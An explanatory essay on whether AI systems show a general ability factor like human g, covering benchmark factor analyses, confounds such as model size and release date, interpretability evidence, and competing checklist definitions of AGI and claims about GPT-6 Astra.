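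The choice of rule can change how many factors are kept. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) had complete scores for nine models on six benchmarks. The second component had as much variance as 1.49 benchmarks, so the generous rule would have kept it. But when he shuffled the scores, the second component reached 1.92 in one shuffle out of 20, so parallel analysis rejected it. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), parallel analysis kept up to three factors, even though one explained almost 70% of the variance.

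Maimon and colleagues also used a wider range of tasks, including summaries, conversation, legal documents and ethical judgment. Their factors often didn't match the obvious categories. Two sets of factual questions, GPQA and TriviaQA, belonged to different factors, apparently because GPQA requires graduate-level reasoning and TriviaQA depends on finding evidence in a text. Mathematics shared a factor with judging whether a summary was faithful, perhaps because both require exactness. Maimon and colleagues don't claim that eight is the only correct number of factors.

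### Is anything left after the first factor?

Zhu tested this by hiding one benchmark at a time and predicting its scores from the other 11, first with one factor and then with three. For the four benchmarks that imitate professional work, three factors explained 3.7 percentage points more of the variance in models' scores than one factor did. The extra factors also helped with the other eight benchmarks. But they helped only with linear prediction methods, which fitted best, and made predictions worse with methods based on decision trees. These scores probably reflect more than one ability, though the additional ones improve the predictions only slightly.

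In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) compared six possible structures of AI ability using more than 4,000 models' answers to individual questions. They preferred one in which each answer depends on a general factor, a factor specific to the benchmark, and noise. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, this structure scored 0.95 at predicting answers, compared with 0.90 for a general factor alone.

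However, the specific factors may not be separate abilities. When the researchers randomly reassigned questions to benchmarks, the more flexible structures still fitted well. The questions in a benchmark called "reasoning" may therefore not form a natural group.

Its sample of 4,000 models also provides weaker evidence than 4,000 unrelated models would, because many of them were modified versions or mixtures of a few base models. A psychologist who tested 4,000 people from a few dozen families would have a similar problem, since relatives resemble one another for reasons unrelated to how abilities are organised.

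Correlations between benchmarks are not always this strong. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) found three factors in 134 models' scores on eight safety benchmarks, and a single factor explained only 47% of the variance. A model's strictness in refusing harmful requests was almost unrelated to its truthfulness (a correlation of 0.01). One benchmark correlated negatively with others in its group because it penalised models for refusing harmless requests. These benchmarks measure behaviour more than ability. A developer may want more caution in one product than in another, whereas almost every developer wants better programming and mathematics.

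Benchmarks about the physical world are closer to the usual pattern. *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* (2026) found that the first component of 12 such benchmarks explained 55% of the variance. Models ranked in almost the same order on this component as on a separate set of general benchmarks (a correlation of 0.95). General capability accounted for roughly half of the agreement between the physical benchmarks. The rest could reflect narrower physical abilities, but the benchmarks test models that interpret images and video, so they provide little evidence about whether a robot could fold a shirt.

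### Size, date and training data

A general factor could appear because some models are bigger than others. The largest models on the leaderboards have more than a hundred times as many parameters, the values that a network learns, as the smallest. Suppose size has a correlation of 0.7 with scores on both a programming benchmark and a medical one, and nothing else links the two sets of scores. They will still correlate at 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49.

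Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, measured how strongly language models' scores on 19 tasks correlate with one another. The average correlation was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed the effect of model size. Size therefore explains some of the positive manifold in AI, but most of it remains.

Kearns makes a stronger claim, that the dominant factor in such studies is largely a stand-in for size. In an ordinary factor analysis of his data, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance the tasks shared. In the model he prefers, which takes size into account, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. But that model also stretches the scores near 0% and 100%, where they have little room to change. When Kearns stretched the scores without including size, he got almost the same result (41%, 37% and 14%). So the dominant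 factor seems to have split because he stretched the scores, and the split is not good evidence that the factor was a stand-in for size.

Hardy and colleagues provide better evidence that the general factor is linked to model size. In their analysis, it rose steeply and consistently with the number of parameters, while most of the benchmark-specific factors hardly changed. The main exception was the factor for MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge, which fits the idea that bigger networks can store more facts.

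Developers mostly don't publish the sizes of the newest models, so Zhu used release date instead. Date accounted for about half of the differences between models on the leading factor. When he removed its effect, the factor's share of the common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. Before he began, he had predicted a fall of at least 15 points. The actual fall was 14.9, so he reported the prediction as failed. Krakauer ran a similar analysis on 19 models and five benchmarks, and the first component's share dropped from 90% to 77%. All ten correlations between the benchmarks were still positive.

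Age causes the same problem in studies of children. If a psychologist tested everyone from five-year-olds to students of 20, vocabulary, arithmetic and shoe size would all correlate strongly. Psychologists normally compare children of the same age, because they want to know why one ten-year-old does better than another. A study of AI models released over several years is more like the mixed-age group. Zhu points out that the date effect is not an error, since newer models really are better. But progress across the whole industry can still look like a connection between abilities.

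Training data is another possible cause. Most developers use overlapping collections of text from the internet, and many try to improve on the same benchmarks. Data that all models share can't create a factor by itself, just as a capacity that works equally well in everybody can't, but developers differ in what they do with that data. A company that can afford more text, better filtering and longer training will usually improve its model's performance in history, law and programming at the same time.

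For these reasons, the general factor in AI need not be the same thing psychologists measure in people. Human g appears among people of the same age, whose brains are fairly similar in size and develop in much the same way. Comparing AI models is more like comparing species with very different brains. The factor could still have a real cause in each case, but there is no reason to expect the cause to be the same.

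Psychologists and benchmark developers also design tests differently. Federiakin (2025), in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*, explains that psychologists usually define an ability first and try to rule out other reasons for a high score. Benchmark developers tend to collect a very large number of questions and hope they represent the subject. Thousands of questions make the score precise, but they can't guarantee that it measures "mathematical reasoning" rather than, for example, memory of similar problems.

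### Has the general factor weakened?

Krakauer argues that the general factor in AI has risen and fallen. He divided models into four periods and analysed each period's scores on four benchmarks, covering general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and programming:

| Period | Models | First component's share |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
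| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer says that in the second period most companies were building larger versions of the same kind of model, so all the abilities improved together. The last period began with reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which work through a problem at length before answering. These models did especially well on hard mathematics and science, and he suggests that a second dimension was beginning to appear.

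Four models are far too few to show this. Krakauer shuffled his data for the third period, which had seven models, and this removed any real connection between benchmarks. The first component still reached 64% in one shuffle out of 20, and chance would produce such a figure more often with four models. Krakauer acknowledges that he can't confirm the second dimension statistically. Four benchmarks are also too few, since by the Ledermann bound they can support only one common factor.

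Krakauer has somewhat better evidence of a decline before the reasoning models arrived. When a fifth benchmark, of graduate-level science questions, is included, the first component's share falls from 92% in the second period to 77% in the third, with seven models in each. He attributes this to companies developing more specialised models. But the share could also have fallen because the models in the third period were more alike in overall ability.

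The correlation between two benchmarks depends partly on how much the tested models differ in general ability. If each score is the sum of a shared general part with a variance of 4 and an independent specific part with a variance of 1, any two benchmarks will correlate at 0.8. In a group of more similar models, the general part might have a variance of only 1. The correlation would then fall to 0.5, even though the abilities are connected in the same way. Easy benchmarks lower the correlation further, because once most models score above 90%, the better ones have little room to score higher.

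Krakauer also thinks that the general factor hides trade-offs between abilities. When he removed the first component from the five benchmarks, seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. But his first component gave almost equal weight to every benchmark, so removing it was nearly the same as subtracting each model's average score. After that subtraction, a model that is above its own average on one benchmark must be below it on another. With five benchmarks, this alone would give an average correlation of about −0.25. So the negative average isn't evidence of trade-offs, though it is still interesting that competition mathematics and graduate science stayed positively correlated (0.59).

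Hardy and colleagues found a more convincing hint of a trade-off. Models set up for chat scored much higher on the factor specific to following instructions, and lower on the one specific to reasoning about long stories. The first result was very stable, but the second was less so. Hardy and colleagues also compared existing models rather than running an experiment.

The larger studies from 2026 show no sign that reasoning models have broken up the general factor. Haznitrama and colleagues found one factor among 156 models, and Zhu found one in a leaderboard from July 2026, nearly two years after o1 appeared. Neither study used the same benchmarks as Krakauer, so the percentages aren't directly comparable.

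### One number for a model

The research organisation Epoch AI relies on these strong correlations to give each model a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 on it in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. The method comes from Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark is

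score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores rise with capability. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, 88% when α(C − D) is 2, and 12% when α(C − D) is −2.

This lets Epoch compare models that never took the same tests. Suppose an old model got 50% on an easy benchmark, a new model got 50% on a hard one, and a third model took both. The third model's two scores show how much harder the second benchmark is, and therefore how much more capable the new model is than the old one.

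The equation has only one number for each model, so it assumes that no model is unusually good at one kind of task. Ho and colleagues say this assumption isn't strictly true. They cite an analysis of nearly the same data that found a second dimension, "Claudiness", named after Anthropic's Claude models. Models that score high on it are good at programming but poor at vision and mathematics. Even so, the single number predicted most benchmark scores well.

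Individual results can be much more uneven than such a number suggests. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models a game in which they had to find tokens hidden in boxes without opening any box unnecessarily. The models could see all their previous moves, so they didn't have to remember them. In one version, GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1 when it saw only pictures of the boxes, but 0.99 when it also received a description in words that added no information. People who had a record of their moves scored 0.98 on average, and their scores did not differ significantly between pictures and text.

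Gemini 3 Pro scored a perfect 1.00 on the easy picture version, but averaged 0.79 on the hard one and varied a lot between attempts. Both models have since been replaced by newer ones, which may have fewer such gaps. Across models, the average score on all the study's tests correlated at 0.86 with the average on standard benchmarks. A single score can therefore be a good guide to which model is better overall without reliably showing whether that model can do a particular job.

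It may also be a poor guide to which model is best. Hardy and colleagues ranked their 4,000 models by the general factor after allowing for size, training methods and who had submitted them. The new ranking broadly resembled the original, but only one model from the original top 1% stayed in the top 1%.

### Specialised parts inside a network

Researchers have to look inside a neural network to find out whether the same parts handle different tasks, because benchmark scores, like human test scores, can't show this. Unlike neuropsychologists, they can switch off whichever units they choose (a unit is a simple element loosely modelled on a neuron), test the network and switch the units back on.

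In 2019 Guangyu Robert Yang and his colleagues trained a single network on 20 simple tasks like those neuroscientists give to monkeys. In one, the network had to remember where a signal had appeared and respond in that direction after a delay, and in another it had to respond in the opposite direction. The training didn't require the network to divide up the work, but many of its units formed clusters that were active in different groups of tasks. When the researchers switched off a cluster, the network got worse at the tasks that used it but could still do others.

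The clusters didn't match the 20 tasks one to one, because tasks with similar requirements shared clusters. The number of clusters also depended on the mathematical rule for how strongly a unit responded to its inputs. Networks with different rules could learn the same tasks but end up organised differently. So the number of tasks a network can do doesn't show how many parts it needs.

Katharina Dobs and her colleagues did a similar study of vision in 2022. Networks trained only to recognise objects were poor at telling faces apart, and networks trained only on faces were poor at recognising objects. A network trained on both tasks did well at each and, without any instruction to do so, largely processed faces and objects separately. Switching off the units that mattered most for faces harmed face recognition much more than object recognition, and switching off those that mattered most for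 objects had the opposite effect.

This is a double dissociation in a network whose whole history the researchers knew. The network started with random connections and no innate face module, and the separation emerged during training. The researchers also found varying degrees of separation for other categories. Like the reading area in the human brain, these specialised parts developed through learning.

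Badr AlKhamissi and his colleagues looked for something like the human language network in 18 LLMs. They used neuroscientists' method for finding it in people to pick out the units that responded more strongly to sentences than to lists of made-up words. Disabling these units badly damaged the models' performance on language tasks, whereas disabling the same number of randomly chosen units did not. The selected units also predicted activity in the human language network better than randomly chosen ones did.

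The researchers used the same approach to look for units specialised in reasoning and in understanding other people, and found them in some models but not others. An LLM can apparently do both without a distinct part for each, so these abilities are poor candidates for faculties that every intelligent system must have.

Showing that reasoning can survive the loss of language is harder in an LLM than in a person. Researchers can give a person with aphasia a puzzle made of shapes, but they usually have to put a problem to an LLM in words. If an LLM gets the answer wrong after its language units are disabled, the damage may have affected how it processes the question rather than how it reasons. Patients with severe aphasia are still much better evidence that language and reasoning can be separated.

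### Shared parts

Other studies have found mechanisms that serve several tasks. Laura Driscoll and her colleagues trained networks on 15 tasks like Yang's and reported in 2024 that the networks reused a few patterns of activity across tasks. One pattern might hold a direction in memory, for example, and another might reverse it. A network that had learned such patterns could combine them to learn a new task faster. This resembles neural reuse in the brain.

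In 2025, researchers at Anthropic asked one of the company's LLMs, Claude 3.5 Haiku, for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. In all three languages, the model used many of the same internal features to represent smallness and the idea of an opposite, then used language-specific features to produce the right word. When the researchers replaced the feature for "opposite" with one for "synonym", the model gave a synonym in each language.

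The same study found that the model had parts for adding particular digits, such as a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. These parts were active when the model did a sum, and also when it worked out the year in a reference to a scientific journal from the volume number. The model therefore used a distinct process for arithmetic in a task that would not normally be called an arithmetic test.

In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues described an internal workspace that different processes share. If disabling such a workspace harmed performance on many kinds of difficult task but not on simple ones, it would be the closest thing in an AI model to the brain's multiple-demand network. It would be a general system alongside the specialised ones, and step 4 of the argument against general intelligence would face the same difficulty in machines as in people.

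### Why "experts" are not faculties

Many LLMs use a design called a mixture of experts. An ordinary LLM processes every token, which is a word or part of a word, with its whole network. In a mixture of experts, each layer contains several blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small component called a router picks a few of them for each token. The main purpose is to save computation, because the model can have a very large number of parameters but use only some of them at a time. The name is misleading because it suggests that each expert specializes in a field such as mathematics, law or poetry.

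The best-known version of Mixtral, which the French company Mistral released in late 2023, has 32 layers with eight experts in each. The router selects two of the eight at every layer, so there are 28 possible pairs per layer and more than 10⁴⁶ routes through the network. The experts in one layer pass their results to those in the next, and no single expert could answer a question alone.

Mistral's researchers checked whether Mixtral's experts specialised in subjects and found that papers on biology, philosophy and physics went to the experts in very similar proportions. The router's choices depended more on the form of the text. For example, it often sent the spaces that indent lines of code to the same experts. Developers also commonly train routers to spread the work evenly, which makes them less likely to send everything about mathematics to one expert.

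Experts can specialise more than this. In OLMoE, a model from the Allen Institute for AI with 64 smaller experts in each layer, some experts were much more active on computer code or scientific papers. AlKhamissi and his colleagues deliberately trained a model with four experts, for language, logic, social reasoning and knowledge of the world. When they removed one, the model got much worse at the corresponding tasks. But the researchers took those four categories from studies of the brain, so the result shows that such a division is possible without showing that intelligence naturally divides that way.

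The scores also provide no evidence that mixture-of-experts models have unusually separate abilities. In the analysis by Hardy and colleagues, these models scored lower on the general factor than ordinary models with the same number of parameters, probably because they use only some of their parameters for each token. They hardly differed from other models on most of the benchmark-specific factors.

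### One way of learning, many parts

None of these separate parts is evidence against a general learning process, because such a process produced all of them. The networks learned by gradient descent, a procedure that repeatedly makes small changes to the connections to reduce the network's errors. The procedure is the same whether the errors concern faces, French or long division. A network will tend to separate two tasks if that reduces errors, and it can use the same parts for both if the tasks have something in common.

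A critic could reply that a general training method doesn't necessarily produce a general network. A method that can train both a face-recognition network and a chess program might be very general, but neither of those systems is. This objection is fair, but it has less force against LLMs, because a single trained LLM can do a wide range of tasks. Many LLMs can also pick up a new task from a few examples in a prompt, without any further change to their connections.

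Training can produce uneven abilities because a network gets good at what its training rewards, and developers have far more text than recordings of people doing physical tasks such as repairing bicycles. This may be why GPT-5 has trouble with pictures of boxes. If so, different training could fix the problem, and the weakness would be better evidence of what the developers had taught the model than of how many kinds of intelligence there are.

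## Can a list of human abilities tell us when AI is general?

A list of human abilities can show where an AI system falls short of people, but we can't use any current list to determine exactly when a system becomes general. Researchers disagree about which abilities belong on the list and how to combine test results, and a test designed for people may measure something else in a machine.

### Ten domains worth ten points each

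The best-known list comes from *A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025). They define AGI as a system with at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To make this measurable, they adapted ten domains from CHC theory, the standard hierarchy of human abilities. McGrew, who wrote a history of that theory, is one of the paper's 33 authors.

Each domain is worth 10 points, which the authors divide among narrower abilities. Reasoning, for example, has two points for deduction, four for induction (discovering a hidden rule), two for working out what other people believe and one for planning. The last point is for a card-sorting test in which the system has to infer the sorting rule from simple feedback on its choices. GPT-5 missed that point and half of those for induction, so it scored 7. Here are the full results:

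| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

GPT-5 did best in mathematics and in reading and writing, with full marks in both. Both models scored zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to learn and remember new things, such as the name of a person the user introduced yesterday. Developers partly get round this weakness by letting a model consult a very long text while it works. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and think they make AI look more general than it is.

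The definition describes each task and gives examples rather than a fixed set of questions, and people judge whether a system can do the task. Developers therefore can't get full marks by training a model on one known test, but two careful graders could give the same model different scores.

In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website still gave scores for only GPT-4 and GPT-5, although newer models had replaced both. Khoja and Hiscott (2025) argued in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* that AI was already halfway to AGI and that ordinary research and engineering would cover most of the remaining distance. In that essay Khoja, who is also one of Hendrycks's coauthors, forecast a 50% chance of a score of at least 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

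"Halfway" is a fair description only if the remaining points are about as hard to get as the earlier ones. GPT-5 scored 30 points more than GPT-4, but none of those extra points were for storing memories, retrieving them or speed.

### A comparison with ordinary people

Ryan Burnell, who led the 2023 study of 29 language models, later worked on a different list at Google DeepMind. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) lists eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. It adds two composite faculties, problem solving and social cognition, which draw on several of the basic ones.

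They propose to assess a system in three stages. First, researchers give it a wide range of tasks for each faculty, ideally private ones that it can't have seen in training. Next, they give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a large, representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. Finally, they calculate the percentage of these people that the system beats in each of the ten faculties, which gives a profile rather than a single score.

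This compares AI with people better than the points system does, because it uses actual human performance. But Burnell and colleagues published profiles only of hypothetical systems, and many of the tests they need don't exist yet. In March 2026, *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a competition with $200,000 in prizes for new tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. DeepMind therefore published its list without good tests for half of the abilities on it.

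The comparison also makes "human level" more demanding than it sounds. Burnell and colleagues say a system that beats the median person in all ten faculties is likely to do well in many real situations. Few people beat the median in all ten. If the faculties were unrelated, one person in 1,024 would do so. If scores follow a bell curve and every pair of faculties correlates at 0.5, the share is one in eleven. That correlation is slightly below the averages Bryan and Mayer found between broad abilities, so the true share may be somewhat higher, but most people would still fall short.

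Most people also could not get full marks on the other list. Hendrycks and colleagues say that 100% represents someone who has mastered everything they test, not just someone with a college degree.

### Two lists of ten

Both lists have ten entries, but they divide the mind differently:

| Ability | Hendrycks and colleagues | Burnell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | A domain | Part of memory |
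| Reading and writing | A domain | Parts of perception and generation |
| Mathematics | A domain | No faculty of its own |
| Seeing and hearing | Two domains | Both part of perception |
| Learning and memory | Three domains | Two faculties |
| Attention | No domain of its own | A faculty |
| Metacognition | No domain of its own | A faculty |
| Social understanding | Spread over several domains | A composite faculty |
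| Control of a body | Left out | Part of generation |
| Speed | A domain | Measured separately |

Some of these differences are only about labels. For example, both teams would test whether a system can work out what someone else believes, but one classes this as reasoning and the other as social cognition. Other differences affect what the teams would test. Hendrycks and colleagues exclude control of a body because they want to measure the mind and not its "actuators or sensors". Burnell and colleagues include it among the actions a system can generate, so a robot that learned to fold shirts would improve its results only on their list.

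Researchers who start from the same theory can produce different lists. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) traces Hendrycks's ten domains back to a version of CHC theory with 16 broad abilities, six of which Hendrycks and colleagues left out. That version treats storing and retrieving long-term memories as one ability, while Hendrycks splits them into two domains. It also separates reaction time from other mental speed, which Hendrycks combines. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) proposes another CHC-based measure of generality that has only five domains but includes a sensory and motor one.

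These choices affect the scores, because each domain counts equally. For example, we could reasonably combine general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics into one domain of schooling. If the eight resulting domains had equal weight, GPT-5's score would fall from 57% to 47%. If we instead combined the three memory domains, which is also reasonable, its score would rise to 65%.

Psychologists have never agreed on how many abilities people have, so it's not surprising that two teams of AI researchers chose different lists. Hendrycks and colleagues call their weights one of many possible configurations, and Burnell and colleagues say they didn't set out to write the definitive account of cognition. GPT-5 beats GPT-4 under all three groupings above, so the lists can still show progress. But a claim that AI is 57% of the way to general intelligence depends heavily on how the researchers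 divided up the abilities.

### What should a zero do to the total?

A system that scores 100% in nine domains and 0% in long-term memory storage would average 90%. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that, despite its high average, such a system would have a form of amnesia that severely limited what it could do. They therefore recommend publishing the score for each domain along with the total.

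The ordinary average, or arithmetic mean, lets strength in one domain make up for weakness in another. A geometric mean penalizes weak domains more heavily. For ten domains, it is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. A single zero makes the product zero, so a system that scores 100% in nine domains and 0% in the tenth would get 0% overall instead of 90%.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, combines these and other averages in one measure. The general formula for *n* domains with scores *s*₁ to *sₙ* is

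M*ₚ* = ((*s*₁*ᵖ* + *s*₂*ᵖ* + … + *sₙᵖ*) / *n*)^(1/*p*)

When *p* is 1, this is the arithmetic mean. As *p* approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and at −1 it is the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even more. Fourati calculates M*ₚ* for values of *p* from −1 to 1 and averages the results. GPT-4 scores 7% on this measure and GPT-5 scores 24%, compared with 27% and 58% in Fourati's calculation of the arithmetic mean (one point more for GPT-5 than in the table above).

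The measure rightly penalises amnesia, but it is very sensitive to small differences between scores near zero. If a system had perfect scores in the other nine domains, raising its memory storage score from 0% to 1% would raise its geometric mean from 0% to 63%. Raising that score the rest of the way to 100% would add only 37 points. Fourati avoids exact zeros by replacing them with a tiny number, but the result then depends on the number chosen. If it is a millionth of full marks, the same system with no memory storage gets a geometric mean of 25%, and if it is a billionth, 13%. Fourati's geometric mean for GPT-5 is 16%, but it would be zero without the replacement.

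Fourati argues that the new scores are more realistic because they are closer to the models' results on hard reasoning tests. Versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on one such test, ARC-AGI-2. This is weak support, since the models would have scored differently on a harder or easier test.

A bigger problem with any measure that heavily penalizes a single zero is that it would underrate some people. A woman blind from birth would score zero for visual processing, so her geometric mean would be 0%. Even with full marks in the other nine domains, she would get only about 38% on Fourati's measure. Nobody would conclude that she lacked general intelligence. Burnell and colleagues accept that a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently. How much a zero matters depends on what the missing ability is for, and an average doesn't include that information.

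### Do human tests measure the same thing in machines?

A short test can be informative about a person because people who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others. Someone who solves unusual puzzles well, for example, will probably also be good at learning a new job. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) argues that we can't assume the same about a machine. Language models can already score above the human average on IQ tests, but few people think this alone makes them AGI.

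Their point is stronger for some tests than for others. A person who repeats eight digits after hearing them has to hold them in mind. A language model may still have the digits in its input, so for the model the test could be closer to copying them from a page. What a test measures depends on who takes it, as Thurstone and Thurstone warned about vocabulary tests.

Benchmark scores correlate strongly across AI models, so a good result on one test is some evidence that a model is better than its rivals on others. But these correlations don't show how any model compares with people. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none for storing memories, whereas a person with full marks in mathematics can almost always remember what happened yesterday.

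Both lists reduce this problem by testing each ability directly instead of inferring the rest from a few puzzles. Researchers still have to make sure each test isolates the ability they want to measure. If a system can search the internet, a history quiz might measure how well it searches rather than what it remembers. Hendrycks and colleagues regard search as another workaround that hides poor memory. Burnell and colleagues would usually test the system with its built-in tools and give the human participants the same tools. The first approach is better for diagnosing what a model lacks, and the second is better for predicting what people could do with it.

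Speed is especially doubtful as a way to compare AI with humans. Psychologists measure reaction time because it varies between people with similar biology. An AI system's speed also depends on its chips and internet connection, which is why Burnell and colleagues don't count speed as a faculty. On Hendrycks's list, a company could raise a model's score by buying faster hardware, without making the model any better at thinking.

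A list of human abilities also leaves out abilities people don't have. Burnell and colleagues mention that some AI systems can already perceive distances with lasers and produce images directly. This omission is serious if we want to know everything a machine can do, especially if one of the missing abilities turns out to be dangerous. It matters much less if AGI just means matching people, since an extra ability can't stop a machine from doing that.

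### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel have a more basic objection to scores like 57%. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in different environments. There are many possible goals and environments, and no neutral way to weigh them. They expect AI to remain a "strange intelligence", superhuman in some areas and worse than people in others. Even in its strongest areas, it could make mistakes that few humans would.

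One of their examples is image recognition. Researchers can make a program misidentify an object it normally recognises by changing a photograph too slightly for people to notice. A 2019 study found that the programs were responding consistently to patterns that people can't see, although critics have taken the errors as proof that such programs don't really understand what they are looking at. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare these errors to our own optical illusions, which we don't regard as evidence that humans lack general intelligence.

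Bizarre errors therefore make it harder to certify that a system has general intelligence, though they don't show that it lacks it. Researchers can test only a limited number of tasks in each domain, and they will naturally choose tasks that reveal weaknesses in people. A system could pass all of them and still fail at something so easy for humans that nobody thought to test it.

Their case against a single scale is less convincing for humans. They cite Gardner on the poor correlations among human skills, but people who do well on one cognitive test tend to do well on others, a pattern called the positive manifold, so one score can summarise a person's results reasonably well.

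When an AI system is better than people at some things and worse at others, its total score on a list of abilities depends on how researchers choose to weight them. If the system matches people at everything on the list, it gets full marks under any weights. A list is therefore better for showing that a system has reached human level than for measuring how far away it is, as long as the list and its tests don't leave out anything important.

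Chilson and Schwitzgebel also ask why humans should set the standard. Apes presumably have general intelligence too, even though they can't spell. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that people are the only existing example of general intelligence. If apes count, people aren't the only example, but psychologists have studied human abilities in far more detail than those of any other species. Legg and Hutter proposed a measure that doesn't favour humans, but nobody can calculate it exactly.

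A list of human abilities is also much clearer than the usual requirement that an AGI be able to do "a wide range" of tasks. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, treats the ten domains as an improvement on that vague standard. With a list, critics can at least say which ability is missing or which test is bad. It's reasonable to use the best list we have, provided that nobody assumes its divisions are natural ones.

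### Having skills and acquiring them

A list of skills may also test the wrong thing. François Chollet argued in 2019 that intelligence is how efficiently a system acquires new skills, not how skilled it is at particular tasks. If engineers know what is on the list, they can train a system for each item, and it may then pass every test but be unable to solve a new kind of problem.

Eric Drexler makes a related distinction, between learning and doing, in *Why intelligence isn't a thing*. We call children intelligent because of what they can learn and adults intelligent because of what they can do. A child may learn quickly but have few skills, while an expert with severe amnesia may have many skills but learn nothing new. Drexler adds that AI developers usually separate learning from doing by training a model, testing it and then releasing it. A released model can therefore resemble the expert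 with amnesia, even if its developer trains a more skilled replacement every few months.

Both lists include some learning. Burnell and colleagues make it one of their ten faculties. Hendrycks and colleagues give ten points for long-term memory storage, and some of their reasoning tests require the system to discover a rule as it goes. But a system that never retained anything new could still score 90% on Hendrycks and colleagues' test, so anyone who agrees with Chollet will think the total gives far too little weight to learning.

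Chollet's ARC-AGI benchmarks test learning more directly. The latest, ARC-AGI-3, puts an AI into a simple game-like environment without instructions, where it has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the benchmark measures both whether a system finishes and how many actions it needs. Someone who solves a puzzle in 20 moves has learned more from each move than someone who needs 200.

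However, the count of actions begins when the game does, so it leaves out everything the system learned in training and everything a human player learned in childhood. *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (Musser, September 2026) reports AI researcher Joscha Bach's view that a truly intelligent system shouldn't need to read the entire internet first. By that standard, a system could learn a new game faster than people and still be a much less efficient learner overall.

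### Has any AI system reached AGI?

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said people might look back and decide that AGI arrived around this time, and that "it might be about this model", according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Three days later Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, wrote "AGI has arrived" without defining the term.

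OpenAI had been less definite elsewhere. Its launch materials didn't formally claim AGI, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. Days before the launch, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term", according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*.

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". The published results don't establish that Astra meets this definition. It scored 59.3% on a benchmark of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on one that tests whether a model can automate a workflow with several steps. These scores don't directly compare Astra with workers, but it left many tasks undone. Live Science reports that in independent tests of tasks from 44 occupations, Astra ranked lower than OpenAI's previous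 model.

Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are much more impressive. It scored 99.9%, and it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels. That score came from a setup that let it keep its reasoning from one move to the next. It scored 62.7% in the standard setup, which removes this reasoning after every move so that models from different companies face the same conditions. The higher figure may be the fairer comparison with people, who also remember their reasoning between moves. Even so, the organisation behind the benchmark says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI, because the puzzles, unlike the real world, are closed environments with fixed rules.

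Nobody appears to have published Astra's score on either list of human abilities. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* comes closest. In August 2025, the consultancy had defined AGI as software that pursues goals across domains by learning skills, collaborating and building tools. It thinks Astra just qualifies, but says the model loses what it learned in the ARC-AGI-3 games when the session ends. If so, Astra would probably do badly on long-term memory storage and fall short of Hendrycks's definition. Gary Marcus, who helped write it, dismissed Huang's announcement as having "no evidence and no definitions".

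Some researchers would call much older systems AGI. Musser reports that Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google treats generality and level of ability as separate dimensions. In his view, a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general even though they could barely write. He therefore thinks AGI arrived when models acquired language. This use of "general" is consistent, but it no longer implies that an AGI can do what people can.

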